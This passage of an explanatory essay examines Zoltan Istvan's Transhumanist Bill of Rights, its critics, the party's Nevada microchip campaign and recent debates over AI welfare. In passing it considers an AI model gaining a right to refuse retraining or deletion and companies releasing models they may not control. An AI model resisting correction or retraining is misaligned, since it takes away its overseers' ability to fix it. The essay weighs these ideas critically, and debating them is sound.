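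Calo and Lomasky also thought the discussion premature. Calo put human-level AI "somewhere between a century and infinity away", and cited an expert who compared the robots of the time to insects. Lomasky argued that existing methods were clever mimicry and probably a dead end. Istvan expected Sophia to be as smart as people in 10 or 20 years. Friedman doubted that such AI would arrive within two decades, but objected to Calo's confidence. He wrote in the Cato Unbound exchange that it could come next week, next century or never, because a breakthrough in programming can be sudden.

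Eight years later, Friedman's caution about forecasts looks wisest, and Istvan was closer than Calo. In July 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, earning a gold-medal score. Axios reported that by September 2026 companies were releasing models they admitted they might not be able to control. Companies still train such models with the methods Lomasky doubted. She was right that skills easy for a small child can be hard for a machine. But the claim that capable AI is a century away is no longer a defensible reason to put off the question of AI rights.

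Greater ability doesn't show whether these systems feel anything. Calo also wanted to put off the question because algorithms were already making decisions about people's lives and liberty, and he thought that discussing imaginary citizens took time away from that problem. His argument is still partly persuasive, since lawmakers have limited time, but the two subjects now overlap more than they did.

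### Version 1.0 and a working AI model

Suppose a company replaces an AI model and wants to delete the old one. If the model is sentient, Article 1 seems to forbid this, because it entitles sentient AIs to an indefinite lifespan. But it is hard to say what has the lifespan. A model is a large file of numbers, and the company may run thousands of copies of it at once. If each running copy is a separate being, closing a conversation could end a life, but if the being is the file, the company could stop every copy without killing anything, as long as it kept the file.

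Friedman asks whether it is murder to save an AI program to disk and never run it again. The article doesn't answer this. A reasonable answer would treat storage as a long sleep, which harms the AI less than deletion but still deprives it of everything it might have done. Companies would notice the restriction in Article 3 sooner. If an AI may do as it wishes with its own intelligence, its developer might need its consent to retrain it.

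All of this depends on the model being sentient, and Version 1.0 doesn't specify who decides. The company has the most information, but if it declared the model sentient, it would lose the right to delete its own product. Asking the model isn't much better. When an interviewer asked Sophia whether robots could be conscious, it replied, "How do you know you are human?" Friedman thought Sophia was only an updated chatbot in a mannequin, with nobody behind its eyes. He thought conversation tests would become less useful as programmers got better at making machines imitate people. A court or an independent panel would be fairer, but it would lack accepted indicators, as does the lucidity test in Version 3.0.

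Article 4, which lists "rogue artificial intelligence" as a threat, can be compatible with Article 1. Human rights law protects people and still lets the police stop a gunman. The two articles could conflict over an AI that seems dangerous but hasn't hurt anyone. Article 4 requires "every reasonable precaution", which could include deleting it, while Article 1 has no exception for suspicion. Governments aren't allowed to kill people just because they might commit murder. Instead of deleting an AI, its operator can stop it, keep the file and investigate. The bill would be more workable if it allowed this and required a hearing before anyone deleted the file.

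### Istvan's position in 2025 and 2026

Istvan hasn't withdrawn his arguments, and in 2025 the biography on his campaign website still presented him as the author of the bill. But he has become more concerned with the dangers of AI and its effect on jobs. OnTheIssues' *Zoltan Istvan on Technology* quotes a January 2025 article in which he warned that programmers could release autonomous AIs "into the wild" even if the law prohibited it. In January 2026 he discussed the end of work in an interview with Ayush Prakash. The interview's title included "Why We Should Emerge with Machines", so he seems to have returned to the idea of merging with them.

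Zoltan Istvan's platform for governor, set out in his campaign's *Issues*, predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025. It promised every Californian home a humanoid robot, free or on lease, to cook, do the laundry, mind the children and, where possible, go to work in its owner's place. Taxes on robot labour would help to pay for a basic income. The platform doesn't mention rights for the robots. This omission fits badly with his comparison of AI rights with civil rights, because a servant that is smarter than its owner and works without pay is the sort of case that should worry him. He could say that household robots won't be sentient, but then he would need a test for sentience, which his bill lacks.

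### Cruelty, control and responsibility

The moral status of AI is now a practical question for companies. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban is a rule for customers that Anthropic can change, so it gives the models no right they could enforce. It also imposes little burden, so it is easier to justify under uncertainty than a right to an indefinite lifespan.

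Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He also calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). He says models will become very hard to control if developers teach them in training that their welfare matters. In terms of the wager, he thinks h is large. His worry applies more to what developers teach a model about itself than to a ban on abusive customers, which a company could adopt without teaching its models that their welfare matters.

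Others worry that people will use AI rights to escape blame. In January 2026, the technologist Jaron Lanier debated Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had debated Istvan the previous April. *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Lanier argued legal and social systems need a clear line of responsibility. Pope Leo XIV made a similar point to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. He warned that giving AI rights or legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law, could obscure human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, 2026). He also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight.

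The concern is reasonable, because a company could blame an accident on an AI that has no money to pay the victims. In 2017 the European Parliament considered a form of "electronic personhood" for advanced robots, mainly to settle who is liable for damage. Lawmakers could also keep the maker liable whatever status the AI has. A ban on cruelty wouldn't change that liability, but if an AI could refuse retraining under Article 3, its maker would have a fair excuse for failing to correct it.

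## How was the bill received, and has it had any effect?

Transhumanists were quarrelling over Istvan before the bill existed. On 2 October 2015, about ten weeks before Istvan took the bill to the Capitol, the religious transhumanist Lincoln Cannon published a petition asking others to disavow Istvan's candidacy. In *Transhumanists Should Disavow Zoltan Istvan Candidacy*, Cannon (2015) accused him of misrepresenting transhumanism, promoting cultural hostility and acting unilaterally. Cannon appealed to the Transhumanist Declaration, an older statement of the movement's principles, under which policy should follow a "responsible and inclusive moral vision".

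Cannon liked Istvan personally and said he would happily vote for an atheist who also represented religious transhumanists. He objected that Istvan presented his own atheism and egoism to the media as if they were part of transhumanism, which made Cannon's work among religious people harder. He compared Istvan to the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation notorious for picketing funerals, which draws attention to Christianity in a way most Christians dislike. He also wrote that at least two of Istvan's advisers had resigned in the previous week because Istvan ran the party without cooperating with others.

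The petition was about a candidate and his party, but some of it also applies to the text he wrote that December. The charge of hostility best fits Article 2, which could penalize a church for lobbying against longevity research but not for lobbying in favor of it. The charge of acting alone also applies, since Istvan names no co-author. The charge of misrepresentation is weaker against the bill than against Istvan himself, because longer lives, morphological freedom and protection from existential risk are common transhumanist aims, and a religious transhumanist could support all of them.

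### The debate with James Hughes

James Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which is technoprogressive: it favours human enhancement with democratic regulation and equal access. He debated Istvan at Harvard's Kennedy School in April 2016. According to VICE's *The Opposing Leaders of the Transhumanist Movement Got Salty in a Debate*, Hughes thought a separate party was a strategic mistake and that transhumanists should form caucuses inside existing parties. He also called Istvan "tone deaf" about disability. Istvan had argued the year before that public money should go towards curing disabilities instead of repairing sidewalks for wheelchair users.

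Istvan pleaded "100 percent guilty". He said the movement was too small to worry about every detail, and that he had chosen policies to attract reporters while still sounding plausible. This is a reasonable way to get a small movement noticed, but it is less suited to writing a bill of rights, because people who take such a document seriously will read every word and ask what it would do.

In the debate, Istvan cited the bill's commitment to morphological freedom. He wanted people to be able to experiment on their own bodies, and surgeons to be able to help them without risking their careers. Hughes, a bioethicist, answered that the history of medicine shows the danger of leaving buyers to look after themselves, which is why the Food and Drug Administration exists. Their positions are closer than they sound, because Article 3 protects what a person does with her own body but doesn't mention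 the company that sells her an implant. A regulator could take a dangerous implant off the market and still leave her free to alter herself.

Hughes also argued that nearly all gains in life expectancy have come from social changes such as sanitation, education and smaller families. He went too far in adding that medicine had contributed almost nothing, since vaccines and antibiotics have saved many lives. But his argument points to a gap in Article 6, which requires governments to offer anti-ageing technologies but would let them neglect the poverty that kills many people before they are old.

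In a letter that IEET (2016) published that November, Hughes complained that some futurists had "wasted efforts in promoting cults of personality and dead-end projects". He named nobody, but Istvan's campaign is an obvious candidate, because Hughes was writing about the parties that futurists had started building in 2015, and he praised the British one. The same letter suggests that he did not object to rights for machines. His institute had promoted rights for non-human persons for years, and in 2013 it held a conference at Yale that brought together campaigners for great apes and whales and philosophers working on robots. Hughes and his colleagues seem never to have published a critique of the bill itself.

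### What the members' votes changed

The party responded to the charge of unilateralism by letting its members vote on the text. Gennady Stolyarov, who organised the vote as chairman, was among those who had objected to Cannon's petition in 2015, because he feared it would divide the movement further. Cannon had replied by praising the Nevada party that Stolyarov was running and regretting that Istvan hadn't done something similar.

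The votes also softened Article 2. Its successor in Version 2.0 is Article IX, which The American Spectator's *The Transhumanist Bill of Wrongs* quotes. Article IX leaves everyone free to form an opinion about life extension, but denies "hostile" cultural, ethnic or religious perspectives the force of law against "peaceful, voluntary measures" for living longer. The quoted passage no longer includes a threat of punishment. A Catholic voter could therefore write to her senator about life extension without breaking any law, although a court might still have to decide whether the senator's vote was hostile or merely cautious.

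The votes only partly provided the broad and participatory account of transhumanism Cannon had asked for, since the voters were people who had joined the party. Membership didn't always reflect commitment. David Colborne, a Libertarian columnist, wrote in The Nevada Independent's *Microchipping weirds me out, too, but banning goes too far* that he had recently learned he had been a member since November 2016, though he couldn't remember signing up.

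### Attacks from outside

Wired's reprint of Version 2.0 in August 2018 brought the bill to the attention of conservative critics. In an American Spectator article that October, Wesley J. Smith called transhumanism authoritarian and anti-human. He objected that rights for all "sentient entities" would destroy the special status of human beings, an argument he also makes against AI rights in general.

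Smith's other main objection was the cost. Version 2.0 obliges governments to offer treatments for ageing, and adds universal health care and a basic income for everyone it covers, including digital minds. Smith wrote "Imagine the cost of that!" about the ageing treatments, but gave no estimate. Some advocates of longevity research expect savings, because people who age more slowly would spend fewer years ill. A treatment that delayed dementia by ten years could save a lot, but the savings from an indefinite lifespan would be less certain, since a person who lives for 300 years may draw a basic income for most of them. Smith also predicted that most of the technology would never exist. If he is right, governments might waste money on research, but they wouldn't have to supply the treatments to everyone.

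Smith also thought the bill might end the use of animals in medical research. That seems mistaken, because ordinary laboratory mice aren't on the bill's list of sentient entities. His suggestion that the bill could stop people from unplugging a self-aware AI was more plausible.

Michael Cook's article in MercatorNet followed in November. He found it impossible to take transhumanism seriously, but he raised a good question about why people who hope to become like the Greek gods would need a bill of rights. The gods spent their time making mortals miserable, he wrote, so it's the rest of us who would need protection from them.

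The bill partly answers Cook's worry by covering ordinary people too. Human beings come first on its list, and Article 3 of the original forbids anyone to use morphological freedom to hurt others. On paper, an unenhanced person and an enhanced neighbour have the same claims against each other. But Cook's worry is about enforcement. Rights protect the weak when courts and police are stronger than whoever might attack them, and courts and police might not be able to control a group with vastly greater intelligence and lifespan.

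Karl Stephan, a professor of electrical engineering at Texas State University, was the most dismissive. In MercatorNet's *The transhumanist bill of goods*, he compared Version 2.0 to the wish list of a very bright teenage boy with little experience of life. He contrasted its authors with the politicians who debated the US Bill of Rights in 1789, elected leaders of a real country who had to live with the result. He also agreed with Smith that transhumanists in power would set up something like communism. That prediction is hard to reconcile with Version 3.0's article on health care, which allows private provision.

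Stephan relied on Smith's article, and Cook credited Smith in BioEdge's *Magna Carta for transhumanists*, a shorter version of his own piece. This may be why the three critics share some readings of the bill, including one that the party disputes.

### Does "ending involuntary suffering" mean euthanasia?

Istvan's first article includes a right to "ending involuntary suffering", which Article IV of the later versions repeats. Cook took this to mean that sentient entities have a right to end their lives. A writer for the British newspaper Metro read it the same way, and Smith thought it seemed to require euthanasia to be legal.

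Stolyarov replied in his 2019 chapter on the party that nobody had intended this. The phrase refers to the work of David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. Pearce thinks science could eventually redesign the biological basis of suffering, so that people would still have better and worse days but no misery. The party has used the article in this sense elsewhere. It published *3 Reasons Why “Ending Suffering” Should Be the #1 Transhumanist Priority*, in which its member Pellissier proposed a website about abolishing involuntary suffering, and an editor's note cited Article IV in support.

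Stolyarov's reading fits the sentence better. The article lists the right beside personhood improvements and an indefinite lifespan, all to be achieved "via science and technology", and a right to die would be odd in the same list as a right to go on living. But the critics' mistake is understandable, because most readers have never heard of Pearce and "ending suffering" is a common euphemism for euthanasia. The bill also adopts only part of Pearce's project. He wants to free all sentient creatures from suffering, including wild animals, but the bill excludes ordinary animals.

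The critics could have made a better case from morphological freedom. If a dying woman may do whatever she wants with her body as long as she doesn't hurt anyone else, she is presumably allowed to end her life. The original bill doesn't settle whether a doctor may help her.

### Fuller and the people who refuse

Steve Fuller raised the right to die in a 2017 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, asking whether a transhumanist government that could make everyone immortal would let people refuse. He noted that Istvan had not addressed this, perhaps because he assumed that everybody would want to live forever. Version 1.0 doesn't settle the question either, but Version 3.0 seems to let people decline the rights it grants.

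Fuller was much friendlier to Istvan than Smith or Cook. He credited Istvan with a clear vision of how science could create "a heaven on earth for everyone". The party shared Fuller's essay with its followers, and Stolyarov (2017) described it in *U.S. Transhumanist Party Discussed* as a mixture of praise and criticism. Fuller was struck that no major scientist or scientific group had endorsed or condemned Istvan. His explanation is that taxpayers fund research partly on faith that it will one day cure their illnesses, and scientists didn't know how to respond to a politician who took this promise more literally than they did. A simpler explanation is that few scientists comment on a candidate who isn't on any ballot.

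Fuller also thought Istvan was wrong to treat the military as a waste of money that could go to longevity research. He argued that people want immortality because they fear being vulnerable, so they would soon want defences against anything that could still kill them. This argument has some merit, because someone who expects to live for a thousand years has more to lose from a war or an engineered virus than someone who expects to live to 80. Istvan's own Article 4 requires precautions against both, and some of those would closely resemble defence spending.

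Fuller's last worry resembles Cook's. Some transhumanists imagine humanity splitting into two species, with the enhanced one setting up sanctuaries for the other. Fuller pointed out that people treated the great apes violently for most of history before thinking to protect them.

### The party's use of the bill in Nevada

Stolyarov also leads the Nevada Transhumanist Party, and the two parties issue joint recommendations on the state's ballot questions. In 2022 Nevadans voted on a constitutional guarantee of equal rights covering race, sex, gender identity, disability and other grounds. Stolyarov (2022), in *Positions on 2022 Nevada Ballot Questions*, wrote that the parties considered it necessary to support the amendment because of the bill, and cited the bill's articles on discrimination and on treating all sapients as individuals. In 2024 he relied on the bill again to support removing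 slavery as a criminal punishment, and added that prison work programmes should be voluntary.

Voters approved both measures, but there is no sign that the parties' support affected the result. The parties could have opposed slavery and discrimination without the bill, as people who have never heard of transhumanism do. They didn't use the bill for the question they cared about most, a plan for ranked-choice voting that Stolyarov called the most important ballot measure in Nevada's political history. He based his argument on the party's platform instead.

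### The microchip law

The party's best claim to have changed a law concerns implanted microchips, which can open doors or make payments. In February 2019 Assemblyman Skip Daly introduced a bill to stop anyone in Nevada from requiring another person to have one. He then added a ban on voluntary programmes, saying "there is nothing beneficial that can come from this" (KNPR, 2019). The Assembly passed the expanded version by 40 votes to none.

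The US Transhumanist Party urged the Senate's judiciary committee to reject Nevada's microchip ban bill, and told Colborne about the bill, after which he wrote his column against it. At the hearing on 26 April, Las Vegas magician Anastasia Synn explained how she used her 21 implants to unlock doors and call her husband. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas magician weighs in on Nevada microchip ban bill* (2019) described her testimony as "stealing the show". On 15 May she joined Stolyarov at a forum the party held in the legislature building, and the committee voted the next day to amend the bill.

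The amendment removed the ban on voluntary implants. It also replaced the general prohibition with one that bars only state and local officials, employers, insurers and people in the bail business from requiring a chip. According to the record for Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill 226* (2019), the Senate passed this version 20 to 1 and the governor signed it on 3 June.

In *Progress in the Politics of Abundance*, Stolyarov (2019) called this the party's "successful effort". The party probably helped, but others also had objections. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Judiciary* (2019) show that several senators already had doubts at the April hearing, almost three weeks before the forum. The committee's chair said that voluntary implants were "where we struggle". The Nevada Technology Association offered to support the bill if Daly dropped that part, and pointed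 out that no other state had gone so far. Nobody at the hearing spoke on the party's behalf, though Synn's testimony helped its cause.

The Transhumanist Bill of Rights seems to have played no part, since neither the minutes nor Stolyarov's account of the campaign mentions it. The principle at stake was morphological freedom, but the Nevada party didn't need Istvan's Article 3 for that. Its own *Constitution and Bylaws* has the same commitment, and the party had registered with the state in August 2015, before he wrote the bill.

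Article 3 protects a person's freedom to have a chip but doesn't address pressure to get one, which the lawmakers had to deal with. Daly was worried about an insurer that offers a discount to customers with a chip, or a casino that wants one in every employee who handles cash. The Nevada Legislature's *Senate Amendment No. 767 to Assembly Bill No. 226* (2019) defines "voluntarily" as "without an incentive or other inducement". A customer who accepts a chip for a discount is therefore not acting voluntarily under that definition, yet the insurer hasn't clearly required her to get one.

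### No takers for the AI provisions

In 2021 Stolyarov wrote to a Nevada legislative committee in favour of "Innovation Zones", areas where technology companies could build new communities with their own local government. In the U.S. Transhumanist Party's *Support for Innovation Zones* (2021), he described how members vote on the wording of the party's documents, but didn't cite the Transhumanist Bill of Rights. He may have thought that rights for digital minds would not help him persuade legislators who were thinking about housing and jobs.

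Stephan wrote that the bill's direct effect on national politics "has been nil", and there is no evidence to the contrary. Anders Sandberg explains in *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0* that legal rights need a legitimate lawmaker and some means of enforcement, and no lawmaker appears to have adopted any of Istvan's articles on AI. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence, with no exception for sentient AI. These laws were apparently not a response to Istvan.
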